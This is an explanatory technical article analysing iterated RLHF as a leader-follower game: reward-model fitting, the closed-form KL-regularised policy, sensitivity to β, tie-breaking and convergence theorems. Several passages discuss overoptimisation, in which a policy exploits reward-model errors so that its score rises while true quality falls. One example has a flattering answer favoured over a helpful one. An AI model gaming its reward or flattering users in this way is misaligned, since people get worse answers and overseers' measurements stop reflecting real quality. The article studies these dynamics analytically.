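# Does reward-model training settle when the policy re-optimises after every update?

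## The training loop, the game, and three meanings of convergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as being helpful or funny. People compare pairs of the system's outputs, developers train a second model to predict which output people prefer, and an optimiser then adjusts the system so that its outputs score well on the second model. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it within one of three parts of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The other two are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

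Researchers call the system in training the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The scoring model is the reward model, and whoever chooses and updates it is the overseer. Developers often repeat the process, collecting new judgements on the changed policy's behaviour, updating the reward model and optimising the policy again. Each update on one side changes the problem on the other, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the changes die out or that the final result is good. If the policy fully re-optimises after every update, the loop resembles a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and another then responds as well as it can. Game theory offers many results on when and where such a process settles.

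### One round of training

A round starts from a language model that already follows instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. This model is also the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from which they measure later drift. For a prompt $x$, the current policy produces two responses, and a labeller picks the better one. If labellers rank more than two responses, developers split the ranking into pairs. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that each label records only which response won, not why it won or which part of the text decided it.

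The overseer then fits a reward model $r(x,y;\phi)$, typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The symbol $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y;\phi) - r(x,y';\phi)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $y \succ y'$ means that the labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$, and the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by supposing that the labeller perceives each response's reward plus random noise, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the response with the larger total. This assumes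 that one number per response can sum up the labellers' taste, a real restriction that will matter later.

Fitting means choosing the $\phi$ that makes the observed choices most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, the overseer minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w;\phi) - r(x,y_l;\phi)\big)\Big].$$

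The average is taken over the comparisons collected so far, and in a repeated loop those comparisons come from the policy. Actual reward models have limited capacity and limited labels, so they fit the policy's common responses well and its rare ones badly. Changing the policy therefore usually changes which reward model fits best. The best fit would be the same for every policy if the reward model were flexible enough to match the labellers everywhere and had unlimited labels covering every response.

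Next comes the policy's turn. The optimiser looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y;\phi)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for straying from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The KL strength $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything its labellers saw, and an unrestrained optimiser can produce nonsense that scores highly. In this failure,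 called overoptimisation, the policy's score on the reward model rises while its quality falls according to the true preferences, which are the judgements the reward model is meant to predict.

The exact solution is the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated scores, but the formula involves a sum over every possible response. Developers so approximate it with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which nudge the policy toward responses that scored well.

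Iterated RLHF repeats the whole sequence on the new policy. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, teams pay for fresh labels and do this because the first reward model learns from the starting policy's responses. Most of those responses deserve low scores, so the model's predictions are inaccurate at the high scores that training pushes the policy toward.

### Leader, follower and two kinds of equilibrium

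In the game version, the overseer is the leader, which commits first, and the policy is the follower, which optimises against that commitment. (Some researchers cast the policy as leader instead, a dispute that needs its own discussion.) *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show why the order of moves matters. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
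|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players move at once. The leader plays Up because it gives a higher payoff than Down whatever the follower does: 1 rather than 0 if the follower plays Left, and 3 rather than 2 if the follower plays Right. The follower can work this out and plays Left, which gives it 1 rather than the 0 it would get from Right. Each player therefore gets 1. Up and Left is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

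Now suppose the leader commits to Down, visibly and irrevocably, before the follower moves. The follower's best response, the move that maximises its own payoff given the commitment, is Right, and the leader gets 2. This pair of moves is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader makes its best choice given that the follower will best-respond to it. Merely promising Down would not be enough because, as Conitzer notes, the leader would still gain by switching to Up, and the follower would anticipate that.

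A leader who can commit to probabilities does better still. If it plays Up 49% of the time and Down 51%, the follower still prefers Right, and the leader averages 2.49. The limit is 2.5, at an even split, where the follower is indifferent. If the leader plays Up slightly more than half the time, the follower switches to Left and the leader's average falls to about 0.5. A small error near the best commitment can therefore lose the leader most of its payoff. An overseer faces the same risk if its policy responds this abruptly, and how abruptly a policy responds depends on $\beta$.

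For reward models, the moves are continuous and the notation changes slightly. The best-response map $\mathrm{BR}$ takes a reward model $\phi$ to the policy $\mathrm{BR}(\phi)$ that maximises the KL-penalised objective under $\phi$. If $f(\phi,\pi)$ measures how well the overseer does with reward model $\phi$ and policy $\pi$, the leader's problem is to choose $\phi$ to maximise $f(\phi,\mathrm{BR}(\phi))$. The overseer decides what $f$ measures, which might be the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses or an estimate of how good those responses are.

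An overseer who refits retrains the reward model on the policy's latest behaviour, treating that behaviour as fixed. One who anticipates instead chooses the reward model based on how the policy will behave after re-optimising against it.

### Three questions inside "does it converge?"

The two overseers can end up with different payoffs in the small game. Suppose the refitting leader starts at Down and the follower plays Right. Treating Right as fixed, the leader sees that Up would give it 3 instead of 2 and switches. The follower then switches to Left. Up is still the leader's better move against Left, so neither player changes again. The process has converged in the everyday sense after one change by each player, but the leader now gets 1, whereas an anticipating leader would have stayed at Down and kept 2.

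One question is whether the iterates, meaning the successive reward models and policies, ever stop changing. They may not. In matching pennies, where the leader wins if two coins match and the follower wins if they differ, players who take turns switching to their best reply cycle forever. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, found similar cycling when training generative adversarial networks, pairs in which one network produces fake data and the other tries to detect it. Updating both networks by ordinary gradient steps could make them cycle, and a leader update that accounted for the follower's reaction removed the cycling.

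An optimiser whose step size shrinks toward zero will slow to a halt almost anywhere, so training can also look settled when it isn't. In one simulation in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) cut the policy's learning rate from 0.05 to 0.001 over the run to steady its late stages. This is ordinary practice, but it makes a flat curve at the end of training weak evidence of a resting point.

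A separate question is whether the limit is any good by the leader's own objective. The leader's payoff depends on $\phi$ directly and also through the policy's reaction, so its derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\phi}\,f\big(\phi,\mathrm{BR}(\phi)\big) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \phi} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{d\,\mathrm{BR}}{d\phi}.$$

A stationary point is a reward model at which the whole sum is zero, so no small change helps to first order. A refitting overseer stops changing the reward model when $\partial f/\partial\phi$ alone is zero. That reward model is already the best fit to the behaviour it induces, so it is a stable point. Since the policy is also best-responding, the pair is a Nash equilibrium (at least a local one). The second term can still be far from zero there, as it was in effect for the leader stuck at Up. Even a stationary point may be only a local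 optimum, or not an optimum at all.

Convergence guarantees are stronger for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Fiez and colleagues prove that when the leader in such a game follows the full derivative, every stable resting point is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. For other games, they prove in general only convergence to a stable attractor, which may not be an equilibrium. RLHF is not zero-sum, because an overseer who wants accurate scores and a policy that maximises score minus a KL penalty are not exact opponents.

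People outside the training run care about whether the limit is good by the true preferences. An overseer can do perfectly well by its own objective and still do badly by this standard. Suppose the policy has collapsed onto one kind of poor answer. The reward model is then trained only on comparisons among near-identical poor answers. It can predict those labels as well as possible, but it has no data from which to learn what it is missing. In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the true utility was known to be a single sharp peak in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a small neural network. Standard iterated training first moved the policy toward the peak, then away from it as the policy overoptimised against the network's errors.

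A loop can also fail to settle without doing harm, as when it cycles forever among policies that labellers like equally well. The cycling matters even less in practice because developers stop after a few rounds. The sections below answer all three questions, both for overseers who refit the reward model and for those who anticipate the policy's response.

### Two senses of "reward shaping"

People often describe what the overseer does in this loop as reward shaping. Here the phrase means any change to the reward that a policy trains on. It also has a narrower technical sense, which covers only changes that leave a fully optimised policy unchanged.

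The narrow sense grew out of failures of the broad one. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. In a simplified version in the slides, each step gives a reward of −1, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back therefore add up to +1, so the agent collects more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

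Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards count for less. In the toy problem a step back now costs an extra 3, and circling earns nothing. In general the bonus lowers the long-run value of every action available in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The ranking of actions stays as it was, and so does the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward by a positive constant, any other change can make some policy look optimal that isn't, unless one knows more about the environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy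 Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the analysis to objectives with an entropy bonus, close relatives of the KL-penalised one.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, there is normally no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and the potential of a finished response is zero. When the bonuses are summed over a whole response, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. The scores of all responses to that prompt shift by the same amount, so the best response does not change. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change either, because it depends only on score differences. A reward model can therefore keep changing in this way indefinitely while the policy stays the same, which is one reason to judge the loop's convergence by the policy as well as by the reward model's parameters.

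Both senses are in current use. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the potential-based theorem to show that its denser reward signal keeps the original optimum. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a learned function that augments a base reward model, and gives the potential-based definition as background. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards lack the potential-based form, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

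In the game, a follower that fully re-optimises has no reason to change its policy after a potential-based change to the reward, so the overseer can influence it only with other kinds of change. This holds only if the follower reaches the optimum. Ng and colleagues reported that well-chosen potentials cut learning time substantially, so a follower that stops partway through re-optimising can still end up with a different policy.

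## How the policy's best response moves with the reward model

In theory, the policy has exactly one best response to any reward model at any positive KL strength β, given by a short formula. We can use the formula to calculate how far the policy moves when the overseer changes the reward model. The loop is hard to settle when small updates to the reward model cause large changes in the policy, and the size of those changes depends mostly on β. The formula assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, so some of its convenient properties fail for neural networks.

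### Deriving the best response

Fix a prompt and write $r(y)$ for the score of response $y$. The score term and the KL penalty in the policy's objective are both averages over the policy $\pi$, so they combine into a single sum:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;=\; -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to one. Dividing by their total, $Z$, repairs this:

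$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

The choice of $\pi$ affects only the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best response. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) stresses that this argument needs no calculus, and traces the formula back to control theory, where it appeared well before researchers rediscovered it for language models. The argument requires only that $Z$ is finite, which is always true for a language model with a length limit because it has finitely many possible responses.

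The best-response policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. This limits how far an overseer can steer the policy. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) lists this bound among the basic properties of such policies. Even at β = 0.1, a response that the reference policy gives once in a billion tries stays rarer than one in 40,000.

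The rewritten objective also shows how close a policy is to its best response. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves that a policy falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Suppose training stops 0.01 short of the maximum. At β = 1 the divergence is 0.01, and the two policies are hard to tell apart. At β = 0.01 the divergence is 1, which is roughly what it would be if the policy always gave one particular response that $\pi^*$ gives only 37% of the time. With a small β, then, the training objective can be almost at its maximum while the policy is still far from its best response.

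### From score changes to policy changes

Comparing two responses removes $Z$ from the formula:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} + \frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}.$$

The reward model affects the policy only through score gaps between responses to the same prompt, so an offset that depends only on the prompt, such as the one from potential-based shaping, leaves the policy unchanged. When the overseer changes a gap, the log-odds between the two responses change by that amount divided by β. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) relies on this to trace models trained on another model's labels, because a small known perturbation of the scores predictably shifts the trained model's odds.

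Multiplying both the scores and β by the same positive number also leaves the policy unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the scores. If refitting doubles every score gap, the effect on the policy is the same as halving β.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. At β = 1, if the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the policy produces them in the same proportion as labellers choose them. Smaller values of β exaggerate the labellers' preference. A gap of 1 means that about 73% of labellers favour one response, and at β = 0.1 the policy favours that response by about 22,000 to one.

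Now suppose that an update from $r$ to $r'$ changes every score by at most δ. For each response,

$$\log\pi^{*\prime}(y) - \log\pi^*(y) = \frac{r'(y)-r(y)}{\beta} - \log\frac{Z'}{Z}.$$

The score change divided by β lies between −δ/β and δ/β. The ratio $Z'/Z$ is the average of $e^{(r'-r)/\beta}$ over the old best response, so its logarithm lies in the same range. Together they can move the log-probability by at most twice that amount:

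$$\big|\log\pi^{*\prime}(y) - \log\pi^*(y)\big| \le \frac{2\delta}{\beta}.$$

In *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) derive this kind of bound from differential privacy, which limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any single record in its data. A standard way to achieve differential privacy is the exponential mechanism, which selects options with probability proportional to an exponentiated score. The KL-regularised policy differs only by the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Their aim is to protect labellers, but in the training loop the same mathematics limits how much one changed label can alter the policy, provided that the label changes the fitted scores only slightly.

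Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that no response's probability moves by more than δ/(2β). Many earlier papers used a bound twice as large, and Nair shows that δ/(2β) can't be improved.

For very small updates there is an exact rate of change. Let $g(y)$ be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length. Differentiating the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g(y)] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\left(g(y),\,\frac{\partial r(y)}{\partial\phi}\right).$$

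If an update raises the scores of longer responses, the policy's average length grows at a rate equal to the covariance between length and the change in score, divided by β. The covariance is taken over the policy's current responses, so rescoring a response it almost never gives has almost no immediate effect. An overseer who anticipates how the policy will respond needs this derivative to compute a hypergradient.

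### A two-response example

With two responses, A and B, that have equal reference probabilities, the policy produces A with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\beta)$, where the gap is A's score minus B's and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose an update lowers A's score from 0.05 to −0.05 and raises B's from −0.05 to 0.05. The gap then goes from 0.1 to −0.1, and δ is 0.1.

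| β | Probability of A before | Probability of A after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 1, the probability of giving A falls by 0.05, almost exactly the maximum Nair's bound allows. At β = 0.01, the bound is 5, which is no constraint because a probability can't change by more than 1, and the policy goes from nearly always giving A to nearly always giving B.

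The update behind this reversal is tiny. A gap of +0.1 corresponds to 52.5% of labellers preferring A, and a gap of −0.1 to 47.5%. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the measured share is 2.5 percentage points. If labellers are close to evenly split, two samples of that size can easily produce gaps with opposite signs. At β = 1, this sampling noise barely changes the policy. At β = 0.01, the policy could reverse from one round to the next even if labellers' views stay the same and the reward model has nearly settled.

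### Ties when there is no KL penalty

At β = 0 the policy gives the highest-scoring response. If one response leads by a clear margin, small updates to the reward model don't change the policy. If several responses share the top score, every mixture of them is a best response, so the best-response map returns a set of policies.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that any rule for picking one deterministic policy from such a set is discontinuous at the tie, assuming finitely many tied options. The proof raises the score of one tied option by an arbitrarily small amount, which makes it the only optimum. A policy that spreads probability evenly over the tied options also jumps. With $m$ tied options, it moves by $(m-1)/m$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.9 for ten. The best achievable score hardly changes, so a developer who watches only the reward curve would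 miss the change in the policy's behaviour.

Xu argues that near-ties are common in language tasks, where many answers can be equally correct, and uses them to explain sudden changes of style and failures to follow instructions. Much of this evidence is other groups' results reinterpreted to fit the theory, so it is weaker than the proofs. Jumps can also be useful. If plain text and a structured format score equally, a small bonus for the structured format can switch the policy to it completely. Xu also shows that an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, removes the jumps. Treating a whole response as a single action gives a bound with the same 1/(2β) constant as Nair's.

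Ties are also a problem for the leader, because its payoff depends on which best response the follower picks. In the small game from the previous section, the even split between Up and Down produces such a tie. Work on bilevel optimisation usually settles ties by convention. *Bilevel Optimization based on Iterative Approximation of Multiple Mappings* (2017) uses the optimistic convention, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the even split is the leader's best commitment and earns 2.5. Under the pessimistic convention, the follower breaks ties against the leader, and the even split earns only 0.5. The leader's payoff then rises slightly as it moves closer to the even split but drops when it gets there, so it has no best commitment.

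Arbel and Mairal (2022) doubt that either convention suits machine learning. In *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, they point out that both require the follower to choose among its optima according to the leader's objective, and the leader to know how the follower will choose. A policy optimiser receives reward scores but has no access to the overseer's wider aims.

When answers tie for the top score in RLHF, the reference policy can determine how often the optimised policy gives each one. As β shrinks toward zero, the closed-form policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the tied answers. Suppose a helpful answer and a flattering answer tie, and the overseer wants the helpful one. If the reference policy gives the flattering answer three times as often as the helpful one, the optimised policy gives it 75% of the time in this limit. Under an optimistic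 analysis, the policy would always give the helpful answer, and under a pessimistic one, it would always give the flattering answer.

KL penalties also ensure a unique equilibrium in a related game, where leader and follower are both language-model policies and the follower responds to the leader's actual answer. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) prove that this game has a unique equilibrium when both players have positive KL weights. Without the penalties, it may have several.

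A loop can drift toward the β = 0 case even if the developer never changes β. With a fixed reference policy, optimising a second time against the same reward model changes nothing. But if the developer instead makes the latest policy the new reference after every round, the multipliers compound. After $k$ rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, which is the best response for a KL strength of β/k. The policy therefore keeps concentrating on the top-scoring responses even when the reward model stays the same.

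### Neural policies

A developer adjusts a network's weights rather than choosing a distribution directly. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that maximising the KL-penalised reward over the weights is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the network's policy to $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is still the target. If the network can represent $\pi^*$, the best policy is still unique, though many settings of the weights may produce it. If it can't, the best response is the policy with the smallest divergence among those it can represent, and there may be more than one.

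A toy case shows how this happens. Each response is two words, each either "yes" or "no". The reference policy is uniform, β is 1, and the reward model scores the matching responses, "yes yes" and "no no", 3.9 points above the mixed ones. The closed-form best response gives each matching pair about 49% of the time. Now suppose the network must generate the two words independently. If it picks "yes" or "no" with equal probability each time, half its responses are mixed, and its divergence from the target is about 1.27. Always answering "yes yes", or always answering "no no", lowers the divergence to 0.71. The best available policies lie close to these two extremes and are equally good, so the KL penalty no longer guarantees a unique best response.

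A slight rise in the score of "no no" breaks the tie, and the best response jumps to the policy near "no no". A gradient-based optimiser that starts near "yes yes" stays there, because every small step away makes its objective worse. Actual language models choose each word based on the earlier ones, so they don't have this limitation. But they have finite capacity, and even when a network could represent the target, training may stop at a local optimum. Where a round ends can therefore depend on whether it starts from the reference model or from the last round's policy. The experiments discussed later provide some evidence on this.

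Arbel and Mairal's game includes a selection map, which takes the leader's choice and the follower's current position and returns the point the follower would reach by following its gradient from there. If the follower has a unique optimum, this is the ordinary best-response map. Otherwise the result depends on where the follower starts, and it can still jump. In one of their illustrations, the follower rests in a circular valley of equally good points. A small change by the leader deforms the valley and turns the resting place into a saddle point, so the follower moves to a different point. They prove that the map is differentiable near local minima if the leader's changes preserve the local shape of the follower's set of critical points. Nobody has established that reward-model updates meet this condition for large language models.

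Much of the theory on reward learning as a bilevel problem avoids the difficulty through its assumptions. Of the six earlier methods that Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) compare in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, four apply only to finite spaces and one requires the policy's optimum to be unique. Their method allows several optima and follows one of them locally. It uses the closed-form policy even when the network can't represent it exactly, and the error in the reward model's gradient grows with the mismatch between the closed-form policy and the network's.

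### Defining the response by the training algorithm

Constraints make the best response even harder to determine. A developer might want the policy to maximise reward while keeping a measure of harmful output below a limit, with the overseer learning both the reward and the harm measure from preferences. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) study problems of this type in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*. The follower may have many optimal policies, and the set of them may not be Lipschitz in the leader's choice, meaning that no fixed multiple of the leader's change limits how far the set moves. Methods that differentiate the follower's exact solution are then unreliable.

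Their remedy is to drop the exact solution from the definition. They fix a randomised training algorithm, including its starting weights and number of steps, and define the leader's objective as

$$\Phi(v) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P_v}\big[G(v,\theta(Z))\big].$$

Here $v$ contains the parameters of the reward and the constraint, $Z$ is the complete random record of one training run, $\theta(Z)$ is the policy that run returns, and $G$ is the leader's loss. Because each run returns one policy, the average over runs is well defined even if the follower has many optima.

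The average also has to change smoothly with $v$. To ensure this, Saxena and Aggarwal replace every reward and constraint value used in training with a weighted coin flip with the same mean. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The leader's parameters then affect training only through the coins' probabilities, and the flips and other random draws fully determine the returned policy. The leader can therefore estimate the gradient of Φ from how its parameters change the probability of each record, without differentiating through the training steps.

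They prove that this procedure finds an approximately stationary point of Φ, with an expected squared gradient of at most $\epsilon_o$. The returned policy's expected reward shortfall and constraint violation are both at most a constant times the larger of the chosen accuracy $\delta_\ell$ and an approximation floor, which longer training can't remove. The number of environment steps required, the sample complexity, is

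$$\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}\big(\delta_\ell^{-6}\,\epsilon_o^{-2}\big),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Setting both accuracies to ε gives $\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}(\epsilon^{-8})$, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 256. This is an upper bound for one method, and a better method might need far fewer steps.

The sixth power comes from three factors of $\delta_\ell^{-2}$. The first arises because a more accurate response needs a longer training run. Longer runs also raise the bound on how sharply the gradient of Φ can change and make the gradient estimates noisier, and each of these effects adds another factor. The coin flips keep Φ smooth, but the smoothness guarantee weakens as the follower gets closer to fully re-optimising.

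Some of the assumptions are hard to meet in language-model training. For every choice the leader might make, some policy must strictly satisfy the constraint. The policy's Fisher matrix, which measures how changes in the weights alter its behaviour, must also stay bounded away from singular, so every change in the weights has to alter the policy. Large networks with redundant weights violate this. The guarantee is also specific to the training algorithm. A developer who changes the starting checkpoint or the number of steps changes Φ, and a reward model that was stationary under the old procedure may not be under the new one.

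## An overseer who refits the reward model to the latest behaviour

If an overseer refits with unlimited labels, each new reward model depends only on the old one, because the old one determines the policy and the policy determines which responses labellers see. A whole round is therefore a single map $T$ from one reward model to the next:

$$T(\phi)=\arg\min_{\phi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\phi)}\big[\ell(z;\phi')\big].$$

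Here $D(\phi)$ is the distribution of labelled comparisons that the policy $\mathrm{BR}(\phi)$ generates, $z$ is one comparison, and $\ell$ is the loss on it. A stable point is a reward model that $T$ maps to itself.

The loop converges from every starting point if $T$ is a contraction, meaning that applying $T$ to any two reward models multiplies the distance between them by at most $q$, for some fixed number $q$ below 1. If $q$ is 0.5, each change the overseer makes is at most half as large as the one before, so the changes shrink towards zero and the reward model approaches a limit. Only one limit is possible, because $T$ would leave the distance between two stable points unchanged, but a contraction with this $q$ has to at least halve it.

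### A loop with one parameter

Suppose a response is a single number $y$, such as the amount of detail in an answer. Its true utility is $U(y)=y(1-ky)$, so detail helps at first and then hurts, and a larger $k$ means that it starts to hurt sooner. The reward model is a straight line, $r(y)=wy$, with one adjustable parameter $w$. The policy pays a cost of $\beta y^2/2$ for moving away from the reference answer at $y=0$. (This is β times the KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by $y$.)

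The policy maximises $wy-\beta y^2/2$, so it chooses $y=w/\beta$. The overseer then observes the utility of that response and sets $w$ to $U(y)/y$, the slope at which the line predicts it exactly. Since $U(y)/y=1-ky$, the map is

$$T(w)=1-\frac{k}{\beta}\,w.$$

Each round multiplies the deviation from the stable point by $k/\beta$ and flips its sign. The loop converges if $k < \beta$, alternates between two values forever if $k = \beta$, and swings more widely each round if $k > \beta$. The table shows the policy's response for $k=0.5$, starting from $w=1$.

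| Round | $y$ when β = 1 | $y$ when β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −1.60 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 4.50 |
| Stable point | 0.67 | 1.11 |

At β = 0.4, the first reward model pushes the policy so far that its response has negative utility. The refitted line slopes downward, the policy moves to the other side of zero, and the next line is steeper than the first.

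At β = 1 the loop settles at $y=0.667$, where the reward model predicts the utility of the policy's response exactly. But utility minus the policy's cost peaks at $y=0.5$, where it is 0.25, compared with 0.222 where the loop settles. The policy adds too much detail because the reward model's slope equals the average benefit per unit of detail, 0.667, while the benefit of adding slightly more at that point is only 0.333. If the overseer doesn't count the policy's cost, the policy adds too little, since $U$ alone peaks at $y=1$.

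### The convergence theorem

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition for $T$ to be a contraction with any number of parameters. The paper is about predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A reward model similarly influences its own future data through the policy trained on it.

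The condition uses three quantities. The first is the sensitivity of the data, ε, which limits how far the data move when the model changes:

$$W_1\big(D(\phi),D(\phi')\big)\le \varepsilon\,\|\phi-\phi'\|.$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The second quantity is the smoothness $s$. When either the data point or the parameters change by one unit, the gradient of the loss changes by at most $s$. The third is the curvature $c$. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\phi\|^2$. (Perdomo and colleagues write β for smoothness and γ for curvature.) Under these assumptions,

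$$\|T(\phi)-T(\phi')\|\le \frac{\varepsilon s}{c}\,\|\phi-\phi'\|.$$

Suppose two overseers start with reward models a distance $d$ apart. Their datasets then differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. The loss on the first overseer's data has zero gradient at that overseer's new fit, so the loss on the second overseer's data has a gradient of at most $s\varepsilon d$ there. Since the loss has curvature $c$, the second overseer's new fit is at most $s\varepsilon d/c$ away from the first's.

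If $\varepsilon s/c$ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of refitting multiplies the distance to it by at most $\varepsilon s/c$. At 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold, while at 0.9 the same reduction can take 66 rounds. In the one-parameter loop, the overseer is in effect predicting the ratio $U(y)/y$ with squared loss. Smoothness and curvature are equal for this loss and the sensitivity is $k/\beta$, so the theorem gives the same threshold we found above.

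Perdomo and colleagues also show that the loop can fail if any one assumption fails. In their first example, the model has a single parameter φ between −1 and 1, the loss is $y\phi$, and the outcome is $y=\varepsilon\phi$. For any positive ε, however small, the best refit is −1 when φ is positive and 1 when φ is negative, so the loop jumps between the two ends. This happens because a linear loss has no curvature. They construct another endless oscillation using a loss that has enough curvature but whose gradient jumps. With squared loss and an outcome of $1+\varepsilon\phi$, the model diverges to infinity for any ε above 1. This last example is the one-parameter loop with the opposite sign, so the model moves in one direction instead of oscillating. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the theorem's guaranteed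 speed is the best possible, because in some problems that satisfy every assumption, refitting approaches the stable point no faster.

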